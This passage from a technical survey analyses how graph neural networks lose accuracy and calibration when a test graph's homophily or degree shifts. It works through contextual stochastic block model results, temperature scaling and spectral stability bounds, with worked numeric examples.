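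| Accuracy (%) | SGC, *Generalized Linear Graph Representation* | GCN, same paper | Linear propagation, Banihashem and colleagues | Best of four nonlinear versions, same paper | GCN, same paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | 83.3 | 77.3 | 68.8 | 77.4 | 60.5 |
| Cornell | 81.5 | 79.5 | 66.5 | 70.7 | 42.2 |
| Wisconsin | 84.4 | 89.5 | 70.8 | 81.8 | 54.4 |
| Chameleon | 41.5 | 58.6 | 55.1 | 56.2 | 42.9 |
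| Squirrel | 26.8 | 44.3 | 41.7 | 41.8 | 30.1 |

In the first paper, SGC is about 17 points less accurate than GCN on Chameleon and Squirrel, but in the second, linear propagation is about 12 points more accurate than GCN on the same two graphs. GCN's accuracy differs between the papers by 14 to 37 points, so the experimental set-up matters at least as much as the nonlinear functions. Banihashem and colleagues point out that both Wikipedia graphs also contain duplicated nodes. The most plausible main reason for SGC's low accuracy on these graphs is that repeated averaging dilutes each node's own features. A linear model can avoid this by mixing those features back in.

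The cleanest comparison is between the linear and nonlinear versions in the second paper, which differ only in propagation. On each of the nine graphs tested, the best of the four nonlinear versions scores higher than the linear one, by 11 points on Wisconsin, 3.5 on Cora and 0.1 on Squirrel. Taking the best of four somewhat favours the nonlinear side, and a poor choice can score far below the linear model, as one version does on Cora, by 27 points.

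Banihashem and colleagues also ran linear and nonlinear propagation on graphs that gain edges over time, including the arXiv citation graph and a graph of products. The two models had similar accuracy throughout. The nonlinear function in that experiment only cuts off values beyond ±2.5, so the models may have been nearly the same. But the same function raised accuracy by 8 points on the Wisconsin graph.

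## Exact results on random graphs with changed homophily or density

The difference-of-powers identity requires both graphs in full and works only if they have the same nodes. Random-graph models remove both restrictions by describing a graph with a few parameters, such as homophily and average degree. One can then calculate how accurate a frozen classifier (one whose weights no longer change) will be on a new graph with different parameters, even if that graph shares no nodes with the training graph.

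### The contextual stochastic block model

The standard random graph model is the contextual stochastic block model (CSBM), which has $n$ nodes in two classes of equal size. Each pair of nodes independently shares an edge with probability $p$ if both are in the same class and $q$ otherwise. A node's features are the mean of its class plus Gaussian noise. The review *Different Statistical Perspectives for Understanding Generalisation in Graph Neural Networks* (2026) describes the model as well suited to this subject, but finds only a few works with concrete statistical guarantees for graph neural networks on random graphs.

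Only a node's position along the line through the two class means helps tell the classes apart. This position, measured from the midpoint between the means, is $r$ plus noise in the first class and $-r$ plus noise in the second. If the noise has variance $s^2$, the signal-to-noise ratio is $\rho = r^2/s^2$. At $\rho = 1$, a classifier that ignores the edges and divides the nodes at the midpoint is right 84% of the time.

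In a large graph, homophily and average degree follow from the two edge probabilities:

$$h = \frac{p}{p+q}, \qquad d = \frac{n(p+q)}{2}, \qquad \frac{p-q}{p+q} = 2h-1.$$

Changing $p$ and $q$ leaves the distribution of features alone, so it produces a purely structural shift, and $h$ and $d$ can vary separately.

### The class signal after K steps

Take a node of the first class and replace its position by the average over its $d$ neighbours, without a self-loop for now. Each neighbour has the expected position $r$ with probability $h$ and $-r$ with probability $1-h$. The expected average is therefore $hr - (1-h)r = (2h-1)r$. Averaging also divides the variance of the feature noise by $d$. A second source of randomness is the number of same-class neighbours, which differs from node to node and adds $4h(1-h)r^2/d$. Bahi, in *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?*,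 derives the resulting mean and variance:

$$\text{mean} = (2h-1)\,r, \qquad \text{variance} = \frac{s^2 + 4h(1-h)\,r^2}{d}.$$

A second step averages over nodes whose expected positions are already $(2h-1)r$ or $-(2h-1)r$, so it multiplies the expected signal by $2h-1$ again. After $K$ steps the expected signal is $(2h-1)^K r$. *A Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Oversmoothing in Graph Neural Networks* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) proves that the actual gap between the class averages is close to this value on dense graphs. For a fixed number of steps, the error is at most of order $1/\sqrt{n(p+q)}$ with high probability.

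| Steps $K$ | Signal factor at $h = 0.8$ | At $h = 0.6$ | Ratio of 0.6 to 0.8 | At $h = 0.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1/3 | −0.6 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 1/9 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.216 | 0.008 | 1/27 | −0.216 |

Lowering homophily from 0.8 to 0.6 removes two thirds of the signal after one step and 96% after three.

A drop in homophily $h$ reduces the factor most when there are only two classes. With $C$ balanced classes, and neighbours from other classes spread evenly among them, Bahi finds that the factor is $(hC-1)/(C-1)$. For 40 classes, as in the arXiv citation graph, it falls only from 0.79 to 0.59 when $h$ drops from 0.8 to 0.6, because the influences of neighbours from many different wrong classes largely cancel out. In real citation graphs, neighbours from other classes tend to come from a few related fields, so less of their influence cancels.

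### Sign changes below one half

When $h$ is below 0.5, most neighbours belong to the other class and $2h-1$ is negative. Each step then moves each class to the other side of the midpoint, so an even number of steps returns it to its original side. At $h = 0.2$, a two-step walk ends in the class where it started with probability $0.2^2 + 0.8^2 = 0.68$, the same as at $h = 0.8$.

Lei, Wang and colleagues (2022) built EvenNet, a network that uses only even numbers of hops, including zero, and they compare the idea to the saying that the enemy of my enemy is my friend. They tested it against GPRGNN, which learns a separate weight for every number of hops, and trained both on CSBM graphs with high homophily. On test graphs of the same kind, GPRGNN reached 95.9% accuracy and EvenNet 95.3%. On test graphs with the opposite homophily and equally informative edges, GPRGNN fell to 53.5%, while EvenNet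 still reached 94.6%. GPRGNN probably ended near chance rather than near zero because its odd hops now pointed to the wrong class while its even hops still pointed to the right one.

An even number of hops protects against a reversal of homophily around 0.5 but not against a loss of homophily. With two hops, a drop in homophily from 0.8 to 0.6 reduces the signal to a ninth of its original strength.

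### Accuracy after one step

If the neighbours are numerous enough for their average to be roughly Gaussian, the mean and variance above give the accuracy of a classifier that divides the nodes at the midpoint:

$$\text{accuracy} = \Phi\!\left((2h-1)\sqrt{\frac{d\,\rho}{1+4h(1-h)\rho}}\right),$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below $x$. With $d = 20$ and $\rho = 1$, the argument is $0.6 \times \sqrt{20/1.64} = 2.10$ at $h = 0.8$, so the accuracy is 98%. At $h = 0.6$ it is $0.2 \times \sqrt{20/1.96} = 0.64$, which gives 74%. The next table shows the accuracy at $\rho = 1$ of a classifier from a homophilous training graph.

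| Homophily of the test graph | 5 neighbours | 20 neighbours | 80 neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 94% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.8 | 85% | 98% | over 99.9% |
| 0.7 | 75% | 91% | 99.6% |
| 0.6 | 63% | 74% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 15% | 2% | under 0.1% |

More neighbours make the classifier more accurate when $h$ is above 0.5 and less accurate when it is below. Higher density can make up for lost homophily, but the increase has to be large. To be as accurate at $h = 0.6$ as it was at $h = 0.8$ with 20 neighbours, the classifier would need about 215 neighbours per node.

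The 74% at $h = 0.6$ is also lower than the 84% that the features give without any graph. Averaging beats the bare features only if

$$(2h-1)^2 > \frac{1+\rho}{d+\rho},$$

which for 20 neighbours and $\rho = 1$ means a homophily above about 0.65. The better the features, the higher this threshold, because averaging then has less noise to remove and more signal to lose.

Networks that keep a node's own features lose less accuracy. In *Matcha*'s simulations, a GPRGNN trained at $h = 0.8$ reached 74% accuracy at $h = 0.2$, where the one-step classifier would misclassify almost every node. In the same simulations, a network trained at average degree 10 reached 86% at degree 2, and one trained at degree 2 reached 93% at degree 10.

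### When weights from one graph work on another

These losses seem to conflict with a theorem that Baranwal, Fountoulakis and Jagannath (2021), in *Graph Convolution for Semi-Supervised Classification*, proved for the same random-graph model. They fit a logistic regression to features after one averaging step, on a graph with edge probabilities $p$ and $q$. They then apply it to an independent graph with other probabilities $p'$ and $q'$ and possibly another number of nodes. As the graphs grow, the share of wrongly classified nodes in the new graph tends to zero. The test loss is at most

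$$C \exp\!\left(-\tfrac{R}{2}\,\lVert\mu-\nu\rVert\,(2h'-1)(1-o(1))\right),$$

where $C$ is a constant, $R$ is the largest size that training allows for the weights, $\mu$ and $\nu$ are the two class means, $h'$ is the homophily of the test graph, and $o(1)$ stands for a quantity that vanishes as the graphs grow.

The proof rests on the positions of the class centres after averaging. They are approximately

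$$\frac{p\mu+q\nu}{p+q} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{q\mu+p\nu}{p+q}.$$

The midpoint of the two centres is $(\mu+\nu)/2$ for any $p$ and $q$, and the direction from one centre to the other is the same whenever $p > q$. The plane halfway between the centres is therefore the same for all graphs with $p > q$. Baranwal and colleagues show that the trained weights must lie close to this plane, so they also suit graphs with other edge probabilities.

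Jiang, Qiu and Huang (2025), in *Does Homophily Help in Robust Test-time Node Classification?*, use the same two facts to compare test graphs for a frozen classifier. They prove that errors become rarer if within-class edges become more likely and between-class edges less likely. A frozen model can therefore do better on a test graph that differs from its training graph. For example, a model trained on a graph with $h = 0.8$ does better at 0.9 than at 0.8. For heterophilous graphs, they prove that lower homophily helps. They also deleted edges from two real test graphs, raising homophily on the arXiv graph and lowering it on Chameleon, and the accuracy of a frozen network rose on both.

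The theorem of Baranwal and colleagues requires the class means to be the same in training and test, and far enough apart relative to the noise. The classes must be balanced. Both graphs must have more within-class edges than between-class edges, by a margin that does not vanish as the graphs grow. Both must also be dense, with $p$ and $q$ well above $(\log n)^2/n$, so the average degree grows without limit. Finally, the number of nodes must exceed the number of features by a large enough factor.

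Density explains most of the apparent conflict. As the degree grows, the accuracy formula tends to 100% at every fixed homophily above 0.5, so in the limit a fall from 0.8 to 0.6 does not reduce accuracy. With 20 neighbours, the same plane gives 98% accuracy at homophily 0.8 and 74% at 0.6. It is still the best plane at 0.6, but the two classes overlap more.

*Matcha* makes this precise by splitting the loss of accuracy in two. One part would disappear if one retrained the final linear classifier on the test graph, and the other part would remain. If homophily or degree falls but $h$ stays above 0.5, the first part is zero. (In the six-node example, refitting did reduce the squared error, but it only rescaled the outputs, which does not change the predicted classes.)

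Changing how much a node relies on its neighbours can recover some of the lost accuracy. In *Matcha*'s model, a node adds $\gamma$ times the average of its neighbours' features to its own, and the best value is $\gamma = d(2h-1)$. With 20 neighbours, that is 12 on the training graph ($h = 0.8$) and 4 on the test graph ($h = 0.6$). For $\rho = 1$, *Matcha*'s accuracy formula, which assumes every node has the same homophily, gives 99.8% on the training graph. On the test graph it gives 88% if $\gamma$ stays at 12 and 91% if $\gamma$ changes to 4, so the change recovers about 3 of the 12 percentage points lost.

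Unbalanced classes create a different problem because they move the midpoint. Suppose $p = 4q$, so that $h = 0.8$ with equal classes, and the first class grows to 80% of all nodes. About 94% of a first-class node's neighbours then belong to its own class, but only half of a second-class node's neighbours do. The centre of the second class now lies on the old dividing line, so the frozen classifier gets half of that class wrong. A new threshold would help a great deal in this case.

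In their experiments, Baranwal and colleagues trained on 400 nodes with $p = 0.5$ and $q = 0.1$, which gives about 120 neighbours per node, and then raised $q$ on the test graphs. With weak features ($\rho = 1$), averaging beat a classifier without the graph even when $q$ was close to $p$. With strong features ($\rho = 64$), averaging became worse than that classifier as $q$ approached $p$. These results agree with the threshold above, which at 120 neighbours is a homophily of about 0.56 for the weak features and 0.80 for the strong ones.

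They also added random between-class edges to Cora, PubMed and a Wikipedia graph, leaving the features unchanged. The task was to separate one class from all the others. On the original graph, averaging gave fewer errors than the features alone in five of the six cases in their main comparison, but adding enough edges could reverse this. In the sixth case, the features alone were better at every noise level.

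### What further steps do to signal and noise

Additional steps shrink the signal, but they also remove noise. Wu, Chen and colleagues call these effects mixing and denoising. As long as each step reaches many new nodes, it divides the variance of the feature noise by the degree $d$, up to constant factors. Each step also multiplies the squared signal by $(2h-1)^2$. The ratio of squared signal to noise variance therefore changes by a factor of about $(2h-1)^2 d$ per step. With 20 neighbours, this factor is 7.2 at $h = 0.8$ and 0.8 at $h = 0.6$. A depth that helps on a training graph with $h = 0.8$ can therefore hurt on a test graph with $h = 0.6$, even though both graphs are homophilous.

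Up to a constant, the square root of the same quantity is the graph's signal-to-noise ratio in the 2026 review of generalisation, $n(p-q)/\sqrt{n(p+q)} = (2h-1)\sqrt{2d}$. This ratio shapes the error curve of a linear GCN on these graphs.

Denoising stops once the walks have covered most of the graph, and the variance never falls below $s^2/n$. Wu, Chen and colleagues put the diameter of such a graph, the largest number of hops between any two nodes, at about $\log n/\log(np)$. This is about five hops in a graph with a million nodes and 20 neighbours each. Mixing continues after denoising stops, which brings the classes closer together without reducing the noise further.

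On a CSBM graph, the normalised matrix has eigenvalue 1 for the component that is the same at every node, and an eigenvalue near $2h-1$ for the component that separates the classes. The other eigenvalues come from the randomness of the edges and are of order $1/\sqrt{d}$. After many steps, the constant component outweighs all the others.

*Analysis of Corrected Graph Convolutions* (Wang, Baranwal and Fountoulakis, 2024) removes that component. If all nodes have the same degree, this means subtracting $1/n$ from every entry of the normalised matrix. The class component then has the largest eigenvalue, provided $2h-1$ is well above $1/\sqrt{d}$. With 20 neighbours, $1/\sqrt{d}$ is 0.22, so a graph with $h = 0.8$ meets this condition easily, since $2h-1$ is 0.6, but a graph with $h = 0.6$ falls slightly below 0.22, since $2h-1$ is 0.2.

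They prove that some linear classifier on the corrected features gets at most a share of nodes wrong that is of order

$$\varepsilon + \varepsilon^K\,\frac{\log n}{4\rho}, \qquad \varepsilon = \frac{C}{(2h-1)^2 d},$$

where $C$ is a constant. The second term comes from noise in the features and shrinks exponentially with the number of steps. The first comes from randomness in the edges, and no number of steps reduces it. On fairly dense graphs the second term becomes negligible quickly. With $p = 1/\sqrt{n}$ and a fixed homophily, for example, three steps are enough.

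Correction therefore prevents the collapse at large depth but does not undo a structural shift. If $h$ falls from 0.8 to 0.6 at the same degree, the first term rises ninefold, and reversing that rise would take nine times as many neighbours. For heterophilous graphs, Wang, Baranwal and Fountoulakis reverse the sign of the matrix, which is harmless if one knows that $p < q$. But a frozen model keeps the sign from its training graph, so at odd depths it predicts the wrong class if the test graph has the opposite sign.

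In simulations with 2,000 nodes, the ordinary GCN lost accuracy as the number of steps grew, while the corrected versions stayed accurate at lower signal-to-noise ratios. On Cora, Citeseer and PubMed, all versions lost accuracy with depth, but the corrected ones levelled off at a much higher accuracy.

Returning to the original features at every step is another way to limit mixing. Wu, Chen and colleagues analyse propagation by personalised PageRank, in which a random walker jumps back to the starting node with probability $\alpha$ before each step. The class signal then keeps the factor

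$$\frac{\alpha}{1-(1-\alpha)(2h-1)},$$

however many steps follow. With $\alpha = 0.1$ it is 0.22 at $h = 0.8$, 0.12 at $h = 0.6$ and 0.06 at $h = 0.2$. The fall from 0.8 to 0.6 leaves 56% of the signal instead of a third, and the sign never changes. In exchange, the method removes less noise. On large graphs or graphs with strong communities, its best accuracy was lower than that of plain averaging.

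### Confidence after a structural shift

A classifier also outputs a confidence for each prediction, and changing the graph can make that confidence misleading. A model is calibrated if, for example, its predictions with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. Bahi derives an exact formula for how calibration changes on CSBM graphs after one averaging step.

The classifier multiplies a node's averaged position by a positive number $a$, which gives a score $t$, and reports the probability $1/(1+e^{-t})$ for the first class. By the results above, the scores of the first class are approximately Gaussian with mean $m = a(2h-1)r$ and variance $v = a^2\big(s^2+4h(1-h)r^2\big)/d$. Those of the second class have mean $-m$ and the same variance. Since the classes are equally common, Bayes' rule gives the true probability of the first class at score $t$:

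$$\frac{e^{-(t-m)^2/2v}}{e^{-(t-m)^2/2v}+e^{-(t+m)^2/2v}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\kappa t}}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{2m}{v}.$$

The number $\kappa$ is the calibration slope. If it equals 1, the reported probability is correct at every score. The model is overconfident if $\kappa$ is below 1 and underconfident if it is above 1.

Calibrating the model on the training graph, with homophily $h_s$, means choosing $a$ so that $\kappa = 1$ there. With this $a$, the slope on a test graph with homophily $h_t$ is

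$$\kappa = \frac{(2h_t-1)\,\big(1+4h_s(1-h_s)\rho\big)}{(2h_s-1)\,\big(1+4h_t(1-h_t)\rho\big)}.$$

For $h_s = 0.8$ and $\rho = 1$, the slope at $h_t = 0.6$ is $(0.2 \times 1.64)/(0.6 \times 1.96) = 0.28$. At $h_t = 0.9$ it is $(0.8 \times 1.64)/(0.6 \times 1.36) = 1.61$. Dividing every score by the temperature $T = 1/\kappa$ restores calibration if $\kappa$ is positive.

| Homophily of the test graph | Slope $\kappa$ | Best temperature | Accuracy of predictions with 90% confidence |
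|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.61 | 0.62 | 97% |
| 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 90% |
| 0.7 | 0.59 | 1.68 | 79% |
| 0.6 | 0.28 | 3.59 | 65% |
| 0.5 | 0 | none | 50% |

With 20 neighbours, the model's average confidence at $h_t = 0.6$ is about 90%, but its accuracy is 74%. Dividing all scores by a positive temperature can correct the confidence but not the accuracy, because it doesn't change any predictions. Below $h_t = 0.5$ the slope is negative, so more confident predictions are more likely to be wrong, and no positive temperature can fix that.

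Bahi describes the slope as independent of degree, but this is true only if the training and test graphs have the same degree. Otherwise the derivation gives an extra factor $d_t/d_s$, the ratio of test degree to training degree. If the degree drops from 20 to 5 while homophily stays at 0.8, the slope is therefore 0.25, about as low as it would be if homophily fell to 0.6. A denser test graph makes the model underconfident.

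Self-loops slightly weaken the effect because a node always belongs to its own class. With 20 neighbours, the slope at $h_t = 0.6$ is 0.32 instead of 0.28, and it reaches zero at $h_t = 0.475$ instead of 0.5. Added feature noise always lowers the slope, so it can only cause overconfidence.

Bahi checked the formula on simulated graphs with $h_s = 0.8$ and $\rho = 1$. The measured slopes followed it for test homophilies from 0.55 to 0.9. The expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy over groups of predictions with similar confidence, rose from 0.004 to 0.25 as test homophily moved away from 0.8. Using the best temperature reduced it to 0.02 or less. Over a range of homophilies and signal-to-noise ratios, predicted and measured best temperatures had a correlation of 0.99 and differed by 0.11 on average. Bahi also proved an upper limit on the calibration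 error, $\tfrac14|\kappa-1|$ times the average size of the scores, but this limit is loose after a large shift. In the example with $h_t = 0.6$, the limit is 0.79 and the actual error is 0.17.

Finding the best temperature normally takes labels from the test graph. Bahi's label-free method, STAC, estimates accuracy in two ways, from the share of predictions above a confidence threshold set on the training graph and from how often predictions agree after small changes to the features and edges. It then sets the temperature so that average confidence matches the lower estimate. On simulated graphs with added feature noise, STAC reduced the calibration error of a two-layer GCN from 0.203 to 0.100, compared with 0.024 for a temperature fitted with test labels.

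It did much worse on five real graphs with added feature noise, where the classifier was a logistic regression on features from several hops.

| Calibration error | Homophily | No correction | STAC | Temperature fitted with test labels | Temperature from training graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roman-empire | 0.05 | 0.145 | 0.200 | 0.022 | 0.206 |
| Amazon-ratings | 0.38 | 0.085 | 0.432 | 0.024 | 0.075 |
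| Tolokers | 0.59 | 0.132 | 0.168 | 0.015 | 0.052 |
| Minesweeper | 0.68 | 0.123 | 0.128 | 0.020 | 0.072 |
| Questions | 0.84 | 0.024 | 0.028 | 0.007 | 0.006 |

A single temperature fitted with labels worked on all five graphs, but STAC was worse than no correction on every one. On Amazon-ratings, STAC estimated an accuracy of 81% when the true accuracy was 38%, so it raised the model's confidence when it should have lowered it.

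Bahi also tested a structural shift by rewiring some of the test edges. On Minesweeper, rewiring 75% of them raised the calibration error from 0.07 to 0.14. The error hardly changed on Questions and Tolokers, because one class is so common there that even random edges mostly join nodes of the same class. A single temperature fitted with labels again kept the error at 0.03 or below on all five graphs.

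The real-graph tests support the claim that one temperature is enough, but they don't check whether the formula predicts its value. The theory guarantees a single temperature only if the shift affects all nodes alike. If homophily falls in one region of a graph and rises in another, the first region needs a temperature above 1 and the second needs one below 1. Bahi tried to set a temperature for each node in a simulation where only half the nodes received extra feature noise. The structural signals used, such as degree and agreement among neighbours, separated right from wrong predictions no better than the model's own scores did.

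## Bounds on the change in outputs and in test error

The accuracy formulas hold only for graphs that follow the assumed random-graph model. Bounds need fewer assumptions, but they only limit how far outputs or test errors can move. Some hold for any two graphs with the same nodes, however their edges were generated.

### From one step to K steps

The spectral norm of a matrix, written $\lVert\cdot\rVert$, is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. For the symmetrically normalised adjacency matrix it is exactly 1, the size of the largest eigenvalue. The difference-of-powers identity splits the change in the $K$-th power into $K$ terms, each containing $E$ once. The norm of a sum is at most the sum of the norms, and the norm of a product is at most the product of the norms, so

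$$\lVert \hat{A}'^K - \hat{A}^K \rVert \ \le\ \sum_{r=0}^{K-1} \lVert\hat{A}'\rVert^{r}\,\lVert E\rVert\,\lVert\hat{A}\rVert^{K-1-r} \ \le\ K\,\lVert E\rVert.$$

*On the Transferability of Spectral Graph Filters* generalises the bound to symmetric matrices with norms up to $c$, for which it is $Kc^{K-1}\lVert E\rVert$. Under row normalisation, the spectral norm can exceed 1 in graphs with hubs, but every row sums to 1, so the same proof works with the largest absolute row sum in place of the spectral norm. The resulting bound applies to the change at each node.

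In the six-node example, $E$ has eight non-zero entries, each 1/3 or −1/3, and its norm is 2/3. The table compares the bound with the relative change, which is the length of the vector of output changes divided by the length of the feature vector.

| Depth $K$ | Bound | Actual relative change | Largest possible with any features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
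| 3 | 2.00 | 0.75 | 0.76 |

At depths 2 and 3, the class-aligned features in the example are nearly the worst possible, so the gap between the bound and the actual change comes from the proof. At depth 3, the proof bounds each of the three terms by 0.67, but their actual sizes are 0.54, 0.26 and 0.15, because each further hop on the ring shrinks the effect. The terms also point in partly different directions, so their sum is smaller than their sizes added together. The bound is already trivial at this depth, since two matrices of norm 1 can differ by at most 2.

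The factor $K$ is realistic when the change is small and the features lie along an eigenvector with an eigenvalue near 1. On a large CSBM graph, each step multiplies the class signal by $2h-1$. If $h$ falls from 0.99 to 0.98, the signal falls by 0.02 after one step and by 0.056 after three, which is almost three times as much. If $h$ falls from 0.8 to 0.6, the signal falls by 0.4 after one step but by only 0.208 after three, compared with a bound of 1.2. The three-step fall is smaller but more harmful, because it removes 96% of the signal, compared with 67% after one step.

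### Other filters and nonlinear layers

Many networks combine several numbers of hops in a polynomial filter, $\sum_k \theta_k \hat{A}^k$. In their 2020 paper, Kenlay and colleagues apply the bound to each power separately and add the results:

$$\Big\lVert \sum_{k=0}^{K}\theta_k\hat{A}'^k - \sum_{k=0}^{K}\theta_k\hat{A}^k \Big\rVert \ \le\ \Big(\sum_{k=1}^{K} k\,|\theta_k|\Big)\lVert E\rVert.$$

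The coefficient of the node's own features, $\theta_0$, drops out, and distant hops count most.

The bound need not grow with depth. Kenlay, Thanou and Dong (2021) prove in *Interpretable Stability Bounds for Spectral Graph Filters* that the filter $(I+\beta(I-\hat{A}))^{-1}$ changes by at most $\beta\lVert E\rVert$. Personalised PageRank has this form after many steps, with $\beta = (1-\alpha)/\alpha$, so a return probability of $\alpha = 0.1$ gives a constant of 9. In the six-node example, this bound allows a relative change of up to 6, but the actual change is 0.77.

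*On the Transferability of Spectral Graph Filters* extends linear bounds to a much wider class of smooth filters, provided $\lVert E\rVert$ is below 1. Its experiment used temperatures recorded at 32 weather stations, with edge weights based on the distances between stations. Averaged over 100 random changes to the graph, the output error of three filters grew in line with the linear bound.

A small constant limits how well a filter can separate components of the features with nearby eigenvalues. To separate them, the filter must respond very differently to the two eigenvalues, but then a small change in the graph can shift an eigenvalue enough to change the filter's response sharply. *Stability Properties of Graph Neural Networks* proves that this trade-off applies to linear filters for components with large eigenvalues. Nonlinear functions can ease it by moving part of those components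 to smaller eigenvalues, where a stable filter can separate them.

The difference-of-powers identity does not cover ReLU, but the bound does, because ReLU never increases the distance between two numbers. At each layer, the new error is at most the mismatch from the changed matrix plus the error from the layer before, times the norm of the weights. For a GCN with $m$ input features, each a column of length 1, this argument from the 2020 paper gives

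$$\lVert H'^{(K)} - H^{(K)}\rVert_F \ \le\ \sqrt{m}\;K\,\lVert E\rVert \prod_{k=0}^{K-1}\lVert W^{(k)}\rVert.$$

The Frobenius norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ of a matrix is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Kenlay and colleagues suspect that the bound is loose in practice. The product of the weight norms can grow exponentially with depth. For example, if every weight matrix has norm 2, ten layers multiply the bound by 1,024.

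### Which edge changes make the norm large

The norm of $E$ is hard to read off a list of changed edges, but it is at most the largest absolute row sum. For rewiring that preserves degrees, the 2020 paper derives

$$\lVert E\rVert \ \le\ \max_u \frac{2R_u}{\sqrt{(d_u+1)(\delta_u+1)}},$$

where $R_u$ is the number of rewirings that involve node $u$, and $\delta_u$ is the smallest degree among the neighbours it loses or gains. In the six-node example, $R_u = 1$ and both degrees are 2, so the formula gives the exact value of 2/3.

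The 2021 paper removes the restriction to unchanged degrees. Each row of $E$ then has three parts: the weights of lost edges, the weights of new edges, and the changes in the weights of remaining edges. Kenlay and colleagues bound the last part using the largest relative change in degree at the node and its neighbours. Their derivation requires that no degree in that neighbourhood doubles, so it is unsuitable for a shift such as the growth of the arXiv graph from 1.2 to 5.1 neighbours per node.

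Changing one edge between nodes of low degree can make the norm large. Suppose two nodes in a graph with a million nodes are joined only to each other. Deleting their edge replaces their two rows of $(1/2, 1/2)$ with $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, so the norm of $E$ is 1. The other 999,998 outputs do not change. The norm is large because it measures the change for the worst possible features, here opposite values at these two nodes and zero everywhere else.

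### The average case

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Stability of Graph Convolutional Neural Networks*, replace the worst features by random ones. Let $F = \hat{A}'^K - \hat{A}^K$, and let $\Sigma = \mathbb{E}[xx^\top]$ be the matrix of expected products between the features of each pair of nodes. Since $\lVert Fx\rVert^2$ is the trace of $Fxx^\top F^\top$, taking the expectation gives

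$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert Fx\rVert^2 = \mathrm{tr}\big(F\,\Sigma\,F^\top\big).$$

This equality depends on the distribution of the features only through $\Sigma$. By Markov's inequality, the squared change exceeds ten times its expected value with probability at most 10%.

If the six nodes have uncorrelated features with mean square 1, $\Sigma$ is the identity matrix and the expected squared change after one step is the sum of the squared entries of $E$, which is 8/9. If each node's feature is its class sign times a random number shared by all nodes, with mean square 1, the expected squared change is 16/9. If all nodes have the same feature, it is zero.

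| Depth | Uncorrelated features | Class-aligned features | Worst-case bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.89 | 1.78 | 2.67 |
| 2 | 0.59 | 2.17 | 10.67 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 3.36 | 24.00 |

At depth 3, the change is five times as large for class-aligned features as for uncorrelated ones, because repeated averaging removes much of the uncorrelated variation on both graphs.

Zhang and colleagues also show which combinations of edges produce the larger value. For the plain adjacency matrix, the expected squared change has one part for each changed edge and another for each pair of changed edges that share a node:

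$$\sum_{\{u,v\}}(\Sigma_{uu}+\Sigma_{vv}) \;+\; 2\sum_{\{u,v\},\{u,v'\}} s_{uv}\,s_{uv'}\,\Sigma_{vv'},$$

where $s$ is 1 for a new edge and −1 for a lost one. Degrees stay the same in the six-node example, so the formula applies after division by 9. Node $a$ loses $c$ and gains $f$. The signs of the two changes are opposite, and so are the features of $c$ and $f$, so the product is positive and the effects add up. The same happens at $c$, $d$ and $f$, which raises the total from 8/9 to 16/9. If a node instead exchanged one neighbour for another of the same class, the product would be negative and the effects would cancel. A fall in homophily is therefore more disruptive than the same number of random replacements. On simulated CSBM graphs, edge changes chosen to make these products positive had the largest overall effect among the patterns that Zhang and colleagues compared.

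For nonlinear networks they have only an upper bound. With ReLU and a normalised adjacency matrix it takes the form

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert H'^{(K)}-H^{(K)}\rVert_F^2 \ \le\ K\,m\prod_k\lVert W^{(k)}\rVert^2\Big((K-1)\,\lVert E\rVert^2\,\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)+\mathrm{tr}(E\Sigma E^\top)\Big).$$

The published formula lacks the leading factor $K$, so the bound can fail. Suppose a network has two layers with weights of 1, and each layer leaves positive features unchanged before the shift but multiplies them by 0.9 after it. The output falls to 0.81 of its former value, a squared change of 0.0361 per unit of $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)$. The published bound is only 0.02 per unit, and including the factor $K$ raises it to 0.04.

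Only the last term depends on how the features correlate across nodes. In the six-node example with three layers and weights of 1, the limit is 18.7 for uncorrelated features and 21.3 for class-aligned ones, close to the worst-case value of 24. The average-case analysis therefore loses most of its advantage after the first layer.

### From outputs to test error

A change in outputs matters only if it affects the error. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Supercharging Graph Transformers with Advective Diffusion*, connect the two in a model where each node has a hidden variable that determines its features. The edges depend on the hidden variables and on the environment. The labels depend on the hidden variables and the edges, by the same rule in every environment. If the loss and the final prediction step have limited slopes, then with high probability

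$$\big|\text{test loss}-\text{training loss}\big| \ \le\ D_{\text{in}} + O\big(\mathbb{E}\lVert Z'-Z\rVert\big) + O\big(\mathbb{E}\lVert Y'-Y\rVert\big).$$

The in-distribution term $D_{\text{in}}$ is the gap between training and test loss when there is no shift. It grows with the flexibility of the model and shrinks as the number of training graphs increases. The model-sensitivity term measures how much the node representations $Z$ change when a test graph replaces a training graph. The label-change term measures how much the true labels change under the same replacement, and it does not depend on the model.

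The last two terms include random variation between graphs as well as the shift, because they compare random graphs from the two environments, which differ even if the environments are the same. For example, suppose each node's output is the average of its 20 neighbours' features, which are 1 or −1 according to class. With $h = 0.8$ in both environments, a node's output differs between two independent graphs by about 0.25 (root mean square). If $h$ falls to 0.6 in one of them, the difference rises to 0.49. About half of the sensitivity term would therefore be present without a shift. Comparing graphs that are as alike as the two distributions allow would remove this excess.

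The bound also adds the change in outputs to the change in labels, although the two can cancel. Suppose the true label of each of the six nodes is the average feature of the node and its neighbours. A one-layer linear model with a weight of 1 then makes no errors on either graph, so the true gap is zero. But both terms of the bound are positive, because the outputs and the labels each change by a vector of length 4/3 between the triangles and the ring. A model that ignored the edges would have a sensitivity term of zero but would be wrong on the ring. Low sensitivity is therefore desirable only if the labels do not depend on the edges that change.

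### Does the change grow exponentially with diffusion time?

Wu and colleagues examine the sensitivity term for local diffusion, a continuous version of linear propagation. The representations follow

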